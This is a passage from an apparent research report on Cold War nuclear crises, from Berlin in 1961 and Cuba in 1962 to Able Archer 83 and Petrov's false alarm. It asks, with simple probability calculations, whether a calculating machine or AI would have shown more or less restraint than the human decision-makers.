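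Civilians were also arguing about limited nuclear use. In July Schelling had written a memorandum for Kennedy that proposed sending a small force along the motorway if the Soviets closed access to Berlin. If the force met resistance, the United States should use a few nuclear weapons to bargain, with messages to show that it was holding back. Bundy noted that the paper made a "deep impression" on the president. Nitze disagreed with it because he did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited. On 10 October he told Kennedy that selective strikes would tempt Moscow into a strategic attack, so the United States should seriously consider a strategic first strike before using any nuclear weapons. He thought the United States could win the exchange "in some real sense" by going first and might well lose by waiting. His superior, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, was present and disagreed.

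### A calculated case for striking first

No other crisis discussed so far gave a calculating system such good grounds for attack. The American advantage was very large and, Nitze believed, shrinking. Kennedy heard a briefing on a surprise attack in July. By October he had Kaysen's outline and had heard both Power and Nitze on the case for striking first, but he did not adopt the idea.

The episode still doesn't show a president refusing to attack. Kaysen, Power and Nitze all made their advice conditional on a lost battle, an inevitable war or a decision to use nuclear weapons, and none of those conditions arose. The limited strike was also unavailable because the Joint Chiefs had not planned it. The evidence therefore can't show what Kennedy would have done if Soviet troops had marched into West Berlin. On 23 October he approved a sequence of responses from a naval blockade through selective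 nuclear strikes to general nuclear war, so he had not ruled out nuclear use.

A rough calculation shows that a machine deciding whether to order the raid would have needed to know both the raid's chance of success and the chance of general war without it. Suppose that a successful raid would kill one million people and end the war, and that a failed one would bring on a general war that killed 230 million, roughly the sum of the official estimates. If the raid had an even chance of working, a system that minimised deaths should order it only when the chance of general war without it was above about 50 per cent. If the raid had a one-in-ten chance, the threshold would be about 90 per cent. Counting only American deaths hardly changes these thresholds, because it lowers the death toll of a general war whether or not the raid is ordered.

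In the autumn of 1961 nobody was fighting in Berlin, and a sensible estimate of that chance would have been far below either threshold. After a defeat on the ground, it might have been above both. The machine would then have had to estimate whether Khrushchev would stop, which Kaysen himself called "a matter of speculation". A machine could also have chosen badly because its designers left out options. It would have chosen the raid every time if they had offered it only SIOP-62 and the raid, whereas Kennedy also kept negotiation as an option.

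The case also shows that calculation can be used against doctrine, a distinction the Brookings commentary tends to blur. A machine trained on the doctrine of 1961 would have learned SIOP-62, and the commentary's fear of such a machine looks justified. But Kaysen used calculation to challenge that doctrine. He estimated the deaths, tested the planners' assumptions and found a way to kill far fewer people if war came. His calculations moved American planning towards moderation by helping to prompt the president's questions, though they did not change the plan. Kaysen recalled that Kennedy instinctively preferred the smallest effective response. The documents do not show whether that instinct came from compassion, distrust of the estimates or fear of losing New York.

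### Firmness, and who paid for the Wall

Kennedy's conduct can also be read as a successful show of strength. He asked for more troops and money in July, and on 21 October, with his approval, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech on American nuclear power to a group of business leaders. Gilpatric implied that Washington knew how few missiles the Soviets had, though he did not reveal the number. He said that American forces could retaliate so heavily that any enemy move that triggered their use would be "an act of self-destruction". Nitze was sure that American nuclear superiority had made Khrushchev back down.

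Khrushchev had dropped his deadline four days before the speech, so the dates do not support crediting the speech. American superiority in general may have influenced him, but the Cornell University Press biography notes that the advantage was much the same in 1958, when he began the crisis, and in early summer 1961, when he approved the Wall. Scholars who study such crises statistically tend to count Berlin as a win for the stronger side. Others reply that this assumes one side won. Khrushchev gave up the treaty, but the Wall had already stopped the flow of refugees.

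The speech also carried a risk. Gilpatric let Moscow know that the United States could count Soviet missiles, which implied that it might be able to destroy them. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, that gives the weaker side a reason to fire early. Kennedy balanced the threat with private letters. He and Khrushchev had begun writing to each other that autumn in search of an accommodation. Burr thinks Kennedy approved the speech to impress on Khrushchev the importance of negotiating. If Burr is right, firmness and restraint were parts of one policy, and it is hard to say which of them worked.

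The settlement harmed the people of Berlin. The Wall divided their city for 28 years, separating families and trapping East Germans under a government that many had been trying to leave, and border guards shot people who tried to cross. Kennedy's choice is easy to defend, because an attempt to tear down the Wall in August 1961 might have killed far more people, but it required little sacrifice from him. A machine instructed to protect Western rights in Berlin would have left the Wall standing just as readily, because its objective would not have included the welfare of anyone on the eastern side.

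## The Cuban missile crisis and cases that cut the other way

During the Berlin crisis, advisers urged a first strike only under conditions that never arose, but in October 1962 Kennedy's generals wanted him to attack within days. On 14 October an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. Kennedy debated the response in secret for a week with the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), a group of his advisers. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private promise that it would withdraw its nuclear missiles from Turkey.

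Historians have moved away from the early accounts, most of them by Kennedy's associates, which described an American victory through brilliant crisis management. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes a dangerous draw that the two sides reached only after miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck.

### Kennedy and the advice to bomb

The Brookings commentary states that almost all of Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet positions. That was roughly true on 16 October, the first day of the debate, when Kennedy himself said that the United States would certainly take out the missiles. It was no longer true by the end of the week, when Kennedy and many of his advisers had changed their minds. The Chiefs still wanted to bomb, but McNamara and a majority of the ExComm preferred the quarantine.

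Kennedy was more isolated on 27 October. Khrushchev had publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Most of the ExComm opposed the trade because it would look like selling out an ally under threat. Kennedy replied that most people would think it fair, and that a war would be hard to justify once the United States had refused the offer.

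On the same day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed the pilot. The ExComm had agreed four days earlier that if this happened, the Air Force would destroy the missile site responsible. Kennedy told the Air Force to wait. Both decisions of 27 October meet the definition of restraint used here. The forceful option was available and had serious backing, and declining it meant giving up the missiles in Turkey in one case and leaving an attack unanswered in the other.

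### What a machine would have advised

Brookings argues that an AI system trained on the ideas of 1962 would probably have attacked. American officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers. No sensor could prove that the Soviet warheads were absent, so the "cautious" course under the doctrine of the day was to destroy the missiles before they became operational. Brookings attributes Kennedy's decision not to attack to the instincts of a man who had seen combat in the Second World War and had watched the bureaucracy botch the April 1961 invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs.

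The U-2 decision supports this argument well. The ExComm had settled on a rule and its condition had been met, so a program written to carry out the rule would have ordered the attack. Kennedy made an exception that nobody had written down. This was fortunate because Soviet officers on the island had fired without Moscow's approval, and an American reply would have punished Khrushchev for something he had not ordered.

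The argument is much weaker for a machine that estimated consequences. On 21 October General Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the Air Force could at best destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. Suppose the Air Force knew of 30 missiles, so that three survived, and each surviving crew had a one in ten chance of firing. The chance that at least one missile was fired at the United States would be about 27 per cent, not counting any missiles the spy planes had missed. Each missile could carry a warhead of about a megaton, enough to wreck a large city. Uncertainty about the warheads was therefore also a reason not to bomb.

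A machine would have had to compare that risk with the risk of leaving the missiles in place. McNamara thought the missiles changed the military balance very little, since the Soviet Union could already hit American cities from its own territory. According to the Cornell University Press biography of Nitze, almost everyone in the administration expected Khrushchev to respond to a full invasion of Cuba by moving against West Berlin. Using these estimates, a machine would have rated the case for attacking as weak.

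According to figures cited in The American Prospect, the United States had about 1,500 medium bombers, 500 B-52s and more than 200 ICBMs at the time of the crisis, while the Soviet Union had 135 long-range bombers and a few unreliable ICBMs. Nitze, who sat on the ExComm, favoured harsher action because he believed that Moscow would back down in the face of such superiority. His biographer concludes that this action would have led Soviet forces to use nuclear weapons against American troops in Cuba. Washington did not know how many of these weapons were already on the island and estimated only about a quarter of the Soviet soldiers there, so a machine given the same intelligence would have made the same mistake as Nitze.

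A planning program would not necessarily have overlooked the quarantine. Nitze had told Kennedy in May 1961 that the Navy could blockade Cuba, although results would come slowly and world opinion would probably be hostile. A program could have kept that option on file, but it might not have had a week to reconsider. On 16 October Kennedy leaned towards the same advice that Brookings expects from the machine, and he moved away from it because he had six days to hear objections before the public knew anything.

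His war record explains less than commentators suggest, because other combat veterans wanted to bomb Cuba. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, had led bombing missions over Germany, and Taylor had parachuted into Normandy.

So the Brookings claim is plausible for a system that follows fixed rules or was trained to reproduce the advice of the Joint Chiefs, but doubtful for one that worked through the likely results of an attack. In either case, the commentary is right to recommend that the ban on letting AI start a nuclear war also cover conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons, because in Cuba the order that could have started such a war was for conventional bombing.

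### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

The quarantine was dangerous too. On 27 October American destroyers were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that had left the Kola Bay in northern Russia on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. In the popular version of what followed, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire his torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused to consent. The story became famous in 2002, when Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

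That version goes back to Vadim Orlov, the head of the submarine's radio intercept unit. Orlov recalled Savitsky ordering the nuclear torpedo to be assembled, a detail that the National Security Archive calls controversial. Peace News compared his account with those of two other officers on board, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov. All three men agreed that Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was still under water, then changed his mind and surfaced. According to Peace News, Arkhipov probably helped persuade him.

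In a 2012 interview, Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, placed the worst moment after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) published his account together with Arkhipov's own recollections. In his account, the submarine came up at night because its batteries were flat. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired their cannon. Savitsky believed that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

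Ketov was not on board, and Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he avoided the subject in his only public statement, at a Moscow conference in 1997. He said that Savitsky was blinded and could not understand what was happening, and that a commander in that state might have dived by instinct and never learned that the aircraft were firing past him. He did not mention his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when citing a newspaper headline. He resented the press for revealing the incident, and the submarine commanders had also left it out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962, so his silence is weak evidence on either side.

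The accounts agree that Savitsky called for the torpedo and that nobody fired it. If Ketov was right about the rest, Arkhipov corrected a factual mistake rather than refusing on moral grounds to use a nuclear weapon. A machine might have made the same correction or confirmed the captain's belief, depending on the quality of its sensors. The blocked stairway may also have mattered as much as what either man did. The episode is a good argument for requiring a second opinion before a launch, but a rather weak one for human judgement in general, since Savitsky panicked.

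### The leaders who created the danger

Kennedy's restraint in October 1962 came after eighteen months of pressure on Cuba. According to the Cornell University Press biography, apparently nobody in the new administration saw the failure at the Bay of Pigs as a reason to ease the campaign against the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. After a National Security Council meeting on 5 May 1961, Admiral Arleigh Burke noted the conclusion that the United States would probably have to intervene sooner or later, but not yet.

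A programme of covert operations, code-named Mongoose, followed. The National Security Archive reports that the first files on it to become public upset the accepted view of the crisis, because they supported the Cuban and Soviet claim that Khrushchev sent the missiles mainly to prevent an invasion. Brookings says he wanted to improve the nuclear balance. He may well have had both motives. In either case, he moved nuclear missiles across the Atlantic in secret, and his government denied it when Kennedy revealed them.

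In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, the sociologist Andreas Glaeser finds it scandalous that two governments came to the brink over relatively minor strategic and political gains. A comparison with machines that starts on 16 October covers how well people escaped the danger but leaves out how they got into it. A cautious calculating system might have advised Khrushchev against the shipment, or Kennedy against Mongoose, although a system told to protect Cuba or to remove Castro might equally have recommended them.

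Castro is the clearest case of a leader who showed less restraint than a simple calculation would have produced. On 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, more likely air strikes than an invasion. If the Americans did invade, he wrote in *Fidel Castro's Letter*, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever". He saw no other solution, however harsh and terrible this one was. He did not know that Khrushchev had already begun to offer Kennedy a settlement (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

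The letter became public in 1990, after Castro gave copies of the correspondence to a French writer, who passed them to *Le Monde* (Los Angeles Times, *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62*). Readers still differ on what Castro was asking for. The Wilson Center's summary of *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (Castro, 1962) describes a retaliatory nuclear strike if Cuba were attacked. But in a reply to Castro quoted by National Review, Khrushchev wrote that Castro had proposed carrying out a nuclear strike first, and that this would mean the start of a thermonuclear world war.

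The two readings are compatible. Castro wanted a nuclear answer to a conventional invasion, which would have been both retaliation and the first use of nuclear weapons. His reasoning follows Schelling's model of surprise attack, since he assumed that after an invasion the Americans would strike the Soviet Union anyway. But he also wrote with feeling, appealing to moral law, the courage of the Cuban people and legitimate self-defence. Khrushchev declined and argued from consequences, saying that millions would have died and the survivors would have blamed their leaders.

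### Threats and delegated authority

Other presidents made nuclear threats without an emergency on the scale of Cuba. In March 1955, while Chinese forces were shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. History News Network argues that such statements were more than public rhetoric, quoting a private letter to Winston Churchill in which he called the Soviets "implacably hostile and seeking our destruction". China offered talks in April, though nobody has shown that the threat was the reason.

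The shelling resumed in August 1958. The military's plans for defending the islands relied on early nuclear strikes against Chinese airfields. Eisenhower had been willing to threaten the same strikes three years before, but he now insisted that American forces begin with conventional weapons and kept the nuclear decision for himself. This is better evidence of restraint than his conduct over Hungary, because the strikes were in the war plans and senior officers supported them.

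Eisenhower also delegated some of his authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1957 he approved the principle that certain senior commanders could use them if an enemy attacked and there was no time to reach the president. Detailed instructions followed by the end of 1959. The purpose was to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the president, which is also the usual argument for an automatic system. Within days of Kennedy's inauguration, Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander facing a major Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach Washington. Kennedy left the instructions in force.

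The main difference between delegating to an officer and delegating to a machine is that an officer with advance authority can still hesitate, though that does not mean hesitation was likely. In his July 1961 memorandum on Berlin, Schelling urged that nobody be able to use a nuclear weapon without specific authorisation as part of the president's plan. The American Prospect reports that control over the weapons was so diffuse that year that the president could not be sure of it, and that establishing control became a priority for him.

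In October 1969 President Richard Nixon used a nuclear alert as a bluff. He wanted Soviet leaders to think that he might do something drastic in Vietnam, so that they would press North Vietnam to settle. For more than two weeks the armed forces raised their readiness in ways that Soviet intelligence would notice and the American public would not, and nuclear-armed B-52s flew patrols over Alaska. Most commanders did not know why. North Vietnam did not change its position. Nixon was relying on Soviet analysts to read real signs of preparation for nuclear war as a message, at a time when the Soviet Union was also close to war with China.

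### Casualty figures and caution

People sometimes behaved recklessly without a calculation, but calculations also sometimes led them to hold back. *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower (23 January 1956)* (Eisenhower, 1956) records a briefing on what a nuclear war would do to the United States. The study predicted an almost total economic collapse. About 65 per cent of the population would need medical care, and most would have no chance of getting it. The Soviet Union would suffer about three times as much damage, but this gave Eisenhower no comfort.

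The study found that a month's warning of a Soviet attack made no real difference to American losses. Eisenhower thought the only way to reduce them was to attack the Soviet Union first during that month. He rejected this because it went against American tradition and because Congress would have had to declare war in secret, which was practically impossible. The study had not considered these reasons, and its casualty figures alone did not rule out a first strike.

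These studies came from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and highly secret staff that gave the National Security Council a yearly estimate of the results of a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) published summaries of its reports. In 1957 the staff described the civilian deaths from attacks on military targets as a "bonus". For the 1958 report, Eisenhower told the staff to include every city in the communist bloc with more than 25,000 people. The imagined attack killed 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days. The staff still concluded that the balance of strength would favour the United States.

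Eisenhower responded that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and that there was no need to pulverise the Soviet Union completely. But he thought the level of destruction in the study was about right. He asked for further work on which targets would best deter Moscow. The answer was a mixture of military and urban targets, which became the basis of SIOP-62. Eisenhower's revulsion at the numbers had led to this plan after two years of staff work, and the plan frightened him.

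Kennedy heard his first briefing from the subcommittee on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Afterwards he is supposed to have told Secretary of State Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." Historians disagree about what he had heard. In 1994 The American Prospect published notes that Colonel Howard Burris had written for Vice President Lyndon Johnson, and presented them as evidence that the Joint Chiefs and the CIA had shown Kennedy a plan for an American surprise attack. The notes refer to "a surprise attack in late 1963", without naming the attacker. Kennedy asked what would happen if the United States struck in the winter of 1962, and Allen Dulles replied that the attack would be much less effective because there would be fewer missiles.

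The summary that the National Security Archive later obtained, with some passages still missing, settles the main point. It describes a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963, beginning with submarine-launched missiles against American bomber bases. Between 48 and 71 million Americans die outright. American retaliation kills 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month. Burris's own notes fit this account better than they fit the Prospect's reading. He recorded Kennedy asking whether anyone had ever assessed the damage a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union, which would be an odd question if Kennedy had just been briefed on a plan for one.

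The Prospect was nevertheless right that American officials studied striking first. The reports for 1962 and 1963 included wars that began with American pre-emption. In 1962 the subcommittee found that the net balance would still favour the United States. A year later it found that neither side could avoid very severe damage, whichever struck first, and Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate. Another study had given McNamara a similar warning in January 1961. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that study expressed little confidence that attacks on Soviet forces alone would prevent unacceptable damage to the United States, even if the United States struck first.

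Calculation of this kind clearly encouraged caution, but its effect on policy is harder to measure. Five days after the July briefing, Kennedy went on television to ask for more money and troops over Berlin. The memories are also unreliable. Rusk dated the remark about the human race to early 1961, and another writer to September. Gilpatric recalled that Kennedy walked out of the briefing and "we never had another one", but Kennedy attended others in 1962 and 1963.

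### What survived crises can prove

None of these crises ended in nuclear war, but this is weak evidence that leaders can manage them, because the same record would not be very surprising even if the risk had been high. Suppose there were ten serious crises, each with the same independent risk of nuclear war. If that risk was 5 per cent, the chance of all ten passing safely would be 60 per cent. It would be 35 per cent if the risk was 10 per cent, and 11 per cent if the risk was 20 per cent.

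Coming through all ten crises is about 5.6 times as likely if each carried a 5 per cent risk as if each carried a 20 per cent risk, so the record should move an open-minded reader some way towards the lower figure. But it doesn't show how the risk was divided among the crises. One crisis with a risk of 34 per cent and nine with 1 per cent give the same 60 per cent chance of coming through as ten with 5 per cent. According to Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even. Martin Hellman estimates that the worst month of that crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the nuclear risk in 66 years, and that the world would have to be extremely lucky to survive more than a few like it.

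Survivor bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that came through it, weakens the inference further. If a crisis had led to a general nuclear war, there might be nobody able to write its history, so people looking back will tend to find a record of successes whatever the risk was. The effect is only partial, because a war in 1962 would have left survivors in much of the world. If war had halved the chance that anyone would be left to count the crises, the ratio of 5.6 would fall to about 3.9.

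Finding out whether compassion or caution prevented war would require comparing crises that ended peacefully with crises that did not, and there are none of the second kind. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) makes the same point about forecasters, who would need many uses of nuclear weapons and near misses to calibrate their estimates but have only a handful of crises. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that the known close calls are also a biased sample, because governments keep others secret. He thinks a fuller list could set a lower limit on the risk, but that case studies cannot yield a precise figure.

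Benoît Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that scholars and governments wrongly treat the absence of nuclear war as proof of control and assume that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into prudence. He uses French sources to show how a nuclear-armed state can become overconfident when it looks back on the Cuban crisis. He wants researchers to treat luck as part of the explanation when an outcome depended on something nobody controlled, such as a signalling officer getting stuck in a stairway. *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow 2023), a later chapter that Pelopidas co-wrote, uses counterfactual analysis, the disciplined study of what might have happened, to argue that the risk of runaway escalation was higher than most people assume.

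Counterfactuals also call for caution here, because they depend on judgements about what Savitsky or Khrushchev would have done next, and a writer who expects disaster can usually find a sequence of events that leads to it. The risk has also changed since 1962. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that both the United States and Russia now have much better procedures for preventing a catastrophe.

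If luck rather than judgement prevented nuclear war in some of these crises, they are poor evidence that people are good at restraint, but they don't show that a machine would have done better. No machine made or recommended any of the decisions described here. Any account of what a machine would have done in October 1962 has to assume its objective, the intelligence it received, the options it could choose from and the time it had to answer, and the recommendation in the reconstruction above changes with those assumptions. The machine's presence would also have changed the crisis. If Khrushchev had known that a computer in Washington would decide how to respond to missiles in Cuba, he might never have sent them, or he might have made sure they were ready to fire before anyone could find them.

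## Warning computers and automatic launch systems

Computers played a part in other Cold War dangers. Both superpowers used them to watch for a nuclear attack, and the Soviet Union also built a system that could pass on an order to retaliate after its leaders were dead. These are real cases of machine calculation in nuclear affairs, though none of the machines had the job imagined in the Brookings commentary.

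### How RYAN measured danger

The most ambitious of these systems was a computer model run by the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. It was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack," or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise." The main American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, most of which the government declassified in 2015. According to the report, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model.

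The model held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and state planners supplied secret data on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, though they preferred 70. They treated 40 as the critical threshold, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

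The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of that point, but censors removed the words showing who said so. The Advisory Board found no sign that the model was connected to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it.

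The worst fault of the RYAN scoring model was an assumption that new data could not correct. KGB analysts believed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they treated a falling Soviet score as a rising danger of war. But the United States had been much further ahead in 1961 and had not attacked. On strategic forces alone, the Soviet Union would have scored well below 40 that year. If analysts had tested the model against the Berlin crisis, it would have wrongly predicted war.

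The KGB used the same name for a worldwide search for signs of an attack. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, made this the service's first priority. Officers abroad had to look for full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and movements of gold and valuable paintings. From February 1983 stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they found nothing. According to the Advisory Board, none of the officers in London who worked on the reports believed an attack was close, but they sent alarming material because Moscow kept asking for it.

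A program that treats reports of this kind as independent can badly misjudge the chance of an attack. Suppose that chance is 1 in 10,000, and ten stations each send a report that is twice as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. If the reports are independent, together they raise the chance to about 9 per cent, but they add almost nothing if all ten stations are answering the same cable from headquarters.

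Historians disagree about how much RYAN mattered in 1983. The entrepreneur Steve Blank, in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, presents it as a main cause of that year's danger and a warning about military AI. He dates the score of 45 to 1983 and says the model already included 292 indicators from agents. But the Advisory Board dates that score to 1984, so it may have come too late to frighten anyone in November 1983. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found in East German files that the list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. A month before NATO's exercise in November 1983, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made.

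The two accounts may partly describe different things. The Advisory Board mainly described a model of national power, and Miles a system for spotting preparations for war. The KGB could have been running the model while still designing the system. Either way, RYAN probably strengthened a fear that its sponsors already had. The Advisory Board suspected that a number from a computer would have appealed to Soviet leaders, because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

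Andropov was inconsistent. In May 1981 he told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a first strike was possible. In July, according to Miles, he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and that they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate.

### Able Archer and General Perroots

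NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, from 7 to 11 November 1983. Some accounts say it began on 2 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrects that date using an American after-action report. In the exercise script, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and then with an all-out attack.

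The timing was bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board in September, and NATO was about to put American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners calculated that these missiles would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. They thought the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its true range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

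The 1983 exercise also had new features. NATO tested new message procedures and simulated moving its forces from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet response was unlike any in earlier years. Commanders in East Germany and Poland stopped ordinary flights, sent nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and kept aircraft on 30-minute readiness around the clock. The Soviets also flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions.

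Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. When he retired in January 1989, he wrote a memorandum asking what might have happened "if we had begun a precautionary generation of forces". The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) describes how the memorandum led to the Advisory Board's study. In its reply, the CIA conceded that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences. The National Security Archive reported in November 2025 that the State Department had quietly deleted both documents from its official history.

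Brookings argues that an AI system trained on the procedures of the day would probably have recommended at least an American nuclear alert. This is plausible if the system had a rule to match the enemy's readiness. But it is not clear that Perroots was resisting such a rule, or that anyone senior was pressing him to act, so his decision is only a loose example of restraint as this report defines it. The Advisory Board concluded that the officers in charge of the exercise, who had not been told that Soviet leaders might be afraid, had acted correctly out of "instinct, not informed guidance".

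They also had little information. American intelligence noticed higher readiness in some Soviet air divisions, but did not learn how far the alert extended until two weeks after the exercise ended. Analysts apparently assumed that units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. A program that recorded missing data as zero would have made the same mistake, and in this case the mistake made a calm response more likely.

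### How dangerous the exercise was

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and were using talk of war as propaganda. The Advisory Board rejected this conclusion in 1990. It had little doubt that Able Archer had worried the Soviet side, and thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer an attack under cover of the exercise. It admitted that it was hard to judge how worried the Soviets had been.

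Miles makes the best case that war was not close. He traces most of the story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew NATO's script in advance and described it as an exercise. Soviet listeners monitored an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real release order. The Politburo's next two meetings, on 15 and 24 November, dealt mainly with domestic business. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the script moved to nuclear use, when commanders who expected a real attack would have had the most reason to stay on alert.

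Other Soviet documents suggest genuine fear. The National Security Archive (2018) published a secret speech in which Andropov spoke of a real risk of war, along with high-level warnings about NATO's autumn exercises. In February 1984 the Soviet General Staff's journal complained that it had become difficult to tell NATO's training from preparation for large-scale aggression.

Miles argues convincingly that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering a strike. But much of the danger that week lay in what would have followed an American alert. Soviet commanders who were calm about an exercise might have been much less calm if the Americans had started loading real weapons. Nobody can say how likely war would then have been. Perroots chose not to respond with an alert, so the peaceful end of the exercise is not evidence of what would have happened if he had.

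The Advisory Board wanted analysts to give each explanation of Soviet behaviour a rough probability, and then to estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose they had seen only a 10 per cent chance that Soviet fear was genuine, but judged that wrongly dismissing it would be 100 times as harmful as wrongly believing it. If the smaller harm counts as 1 unit, dismissing the fear has an expected loss of 10 units and believing it has an expected loss of 0.9. A machine could do this kind of expected-loss reasoning, and in this example it would have favoured caution.

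President Ronald Reagan reached a similar view without doing any calculations. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack.

### Petrov's five missiles

Six weeks before Able Archer, on 26 September, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. According to Brookings, sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

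Petrov could not have started a war himself. The Advisory Board believed that at most three political leaders could authorise a Soviet launch, and that only they could release the codes that unlocked the missiles. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected and whether to believe it. According to Miles, the General Staff accepted his conclusion at once. Miles takes this as a sign that its officers did not expect an attack, but they may simply have distrusted the system, which was only a year old. A confident report of an attack would have gone to a leadership weakened by illness, since Andropov, by then general secretary of the party, suffered kidney failure late that month.

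Brookings says Petrov acted on instinct, but the reason it gives for his decision is probabilistic. A real American attack would almost certainly have been much larger, because five missiles could do little to prevent retaliation.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this reason matters. Suppose that the chance of an American attack during a given watch is 1 in 10,000, and that the chance of a false alarm showing five missiles during a watch without an attack is 1 in 1,000. If every real attack would produce this alarm, ten million watches would include about 1,000 real attacks and about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that Petrov was seeing a real attack would be about 9 per cent. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would show five missiles, about 10 real attacks would produce the alarm, compared with the same 10,000 false alarms,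 and the chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

A well-specified machine could therefore have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. Brookings suggests that an automated control centre might have interpreted the five missiles as a strike on the Soviet leadership. Even if half of all American attacks would have begun with five missiles, the chance that this was a real attack would have been only about 5 per cent. Distrust of the new satellites would have lowered it further. If such alarms occurred in 1 in 100 watches when there was no attack, the chance would have been at most 1 per cent, even if every American attack would have begun with five missiles.

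The starting estimate is the more dangerous input. If the designers had believed the KGB's warnings and set the prior chance of attack at 1 in 100, the same alarm would have meant a 91 per cent chance of a real attack, assuming that every real attack would produce the same alarm. This is far above the 60 per cent at which the government in the earlier example would strike first. Petrov's point about the number of missiles would have lowered the figure to about 9 per cent, but a machine would have made that correction only if its designers had thought to include it.

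Time also limited what anyone could check. The Advisory Board estimated that satellites had extended Soviet warning of an American missile attack to about 30 minutes, compared with about 13 from the older radars around the country's borders. The radars therefore could not confirm or contradict a satellite warning for the first 15 minutes or so.

### American false alarms

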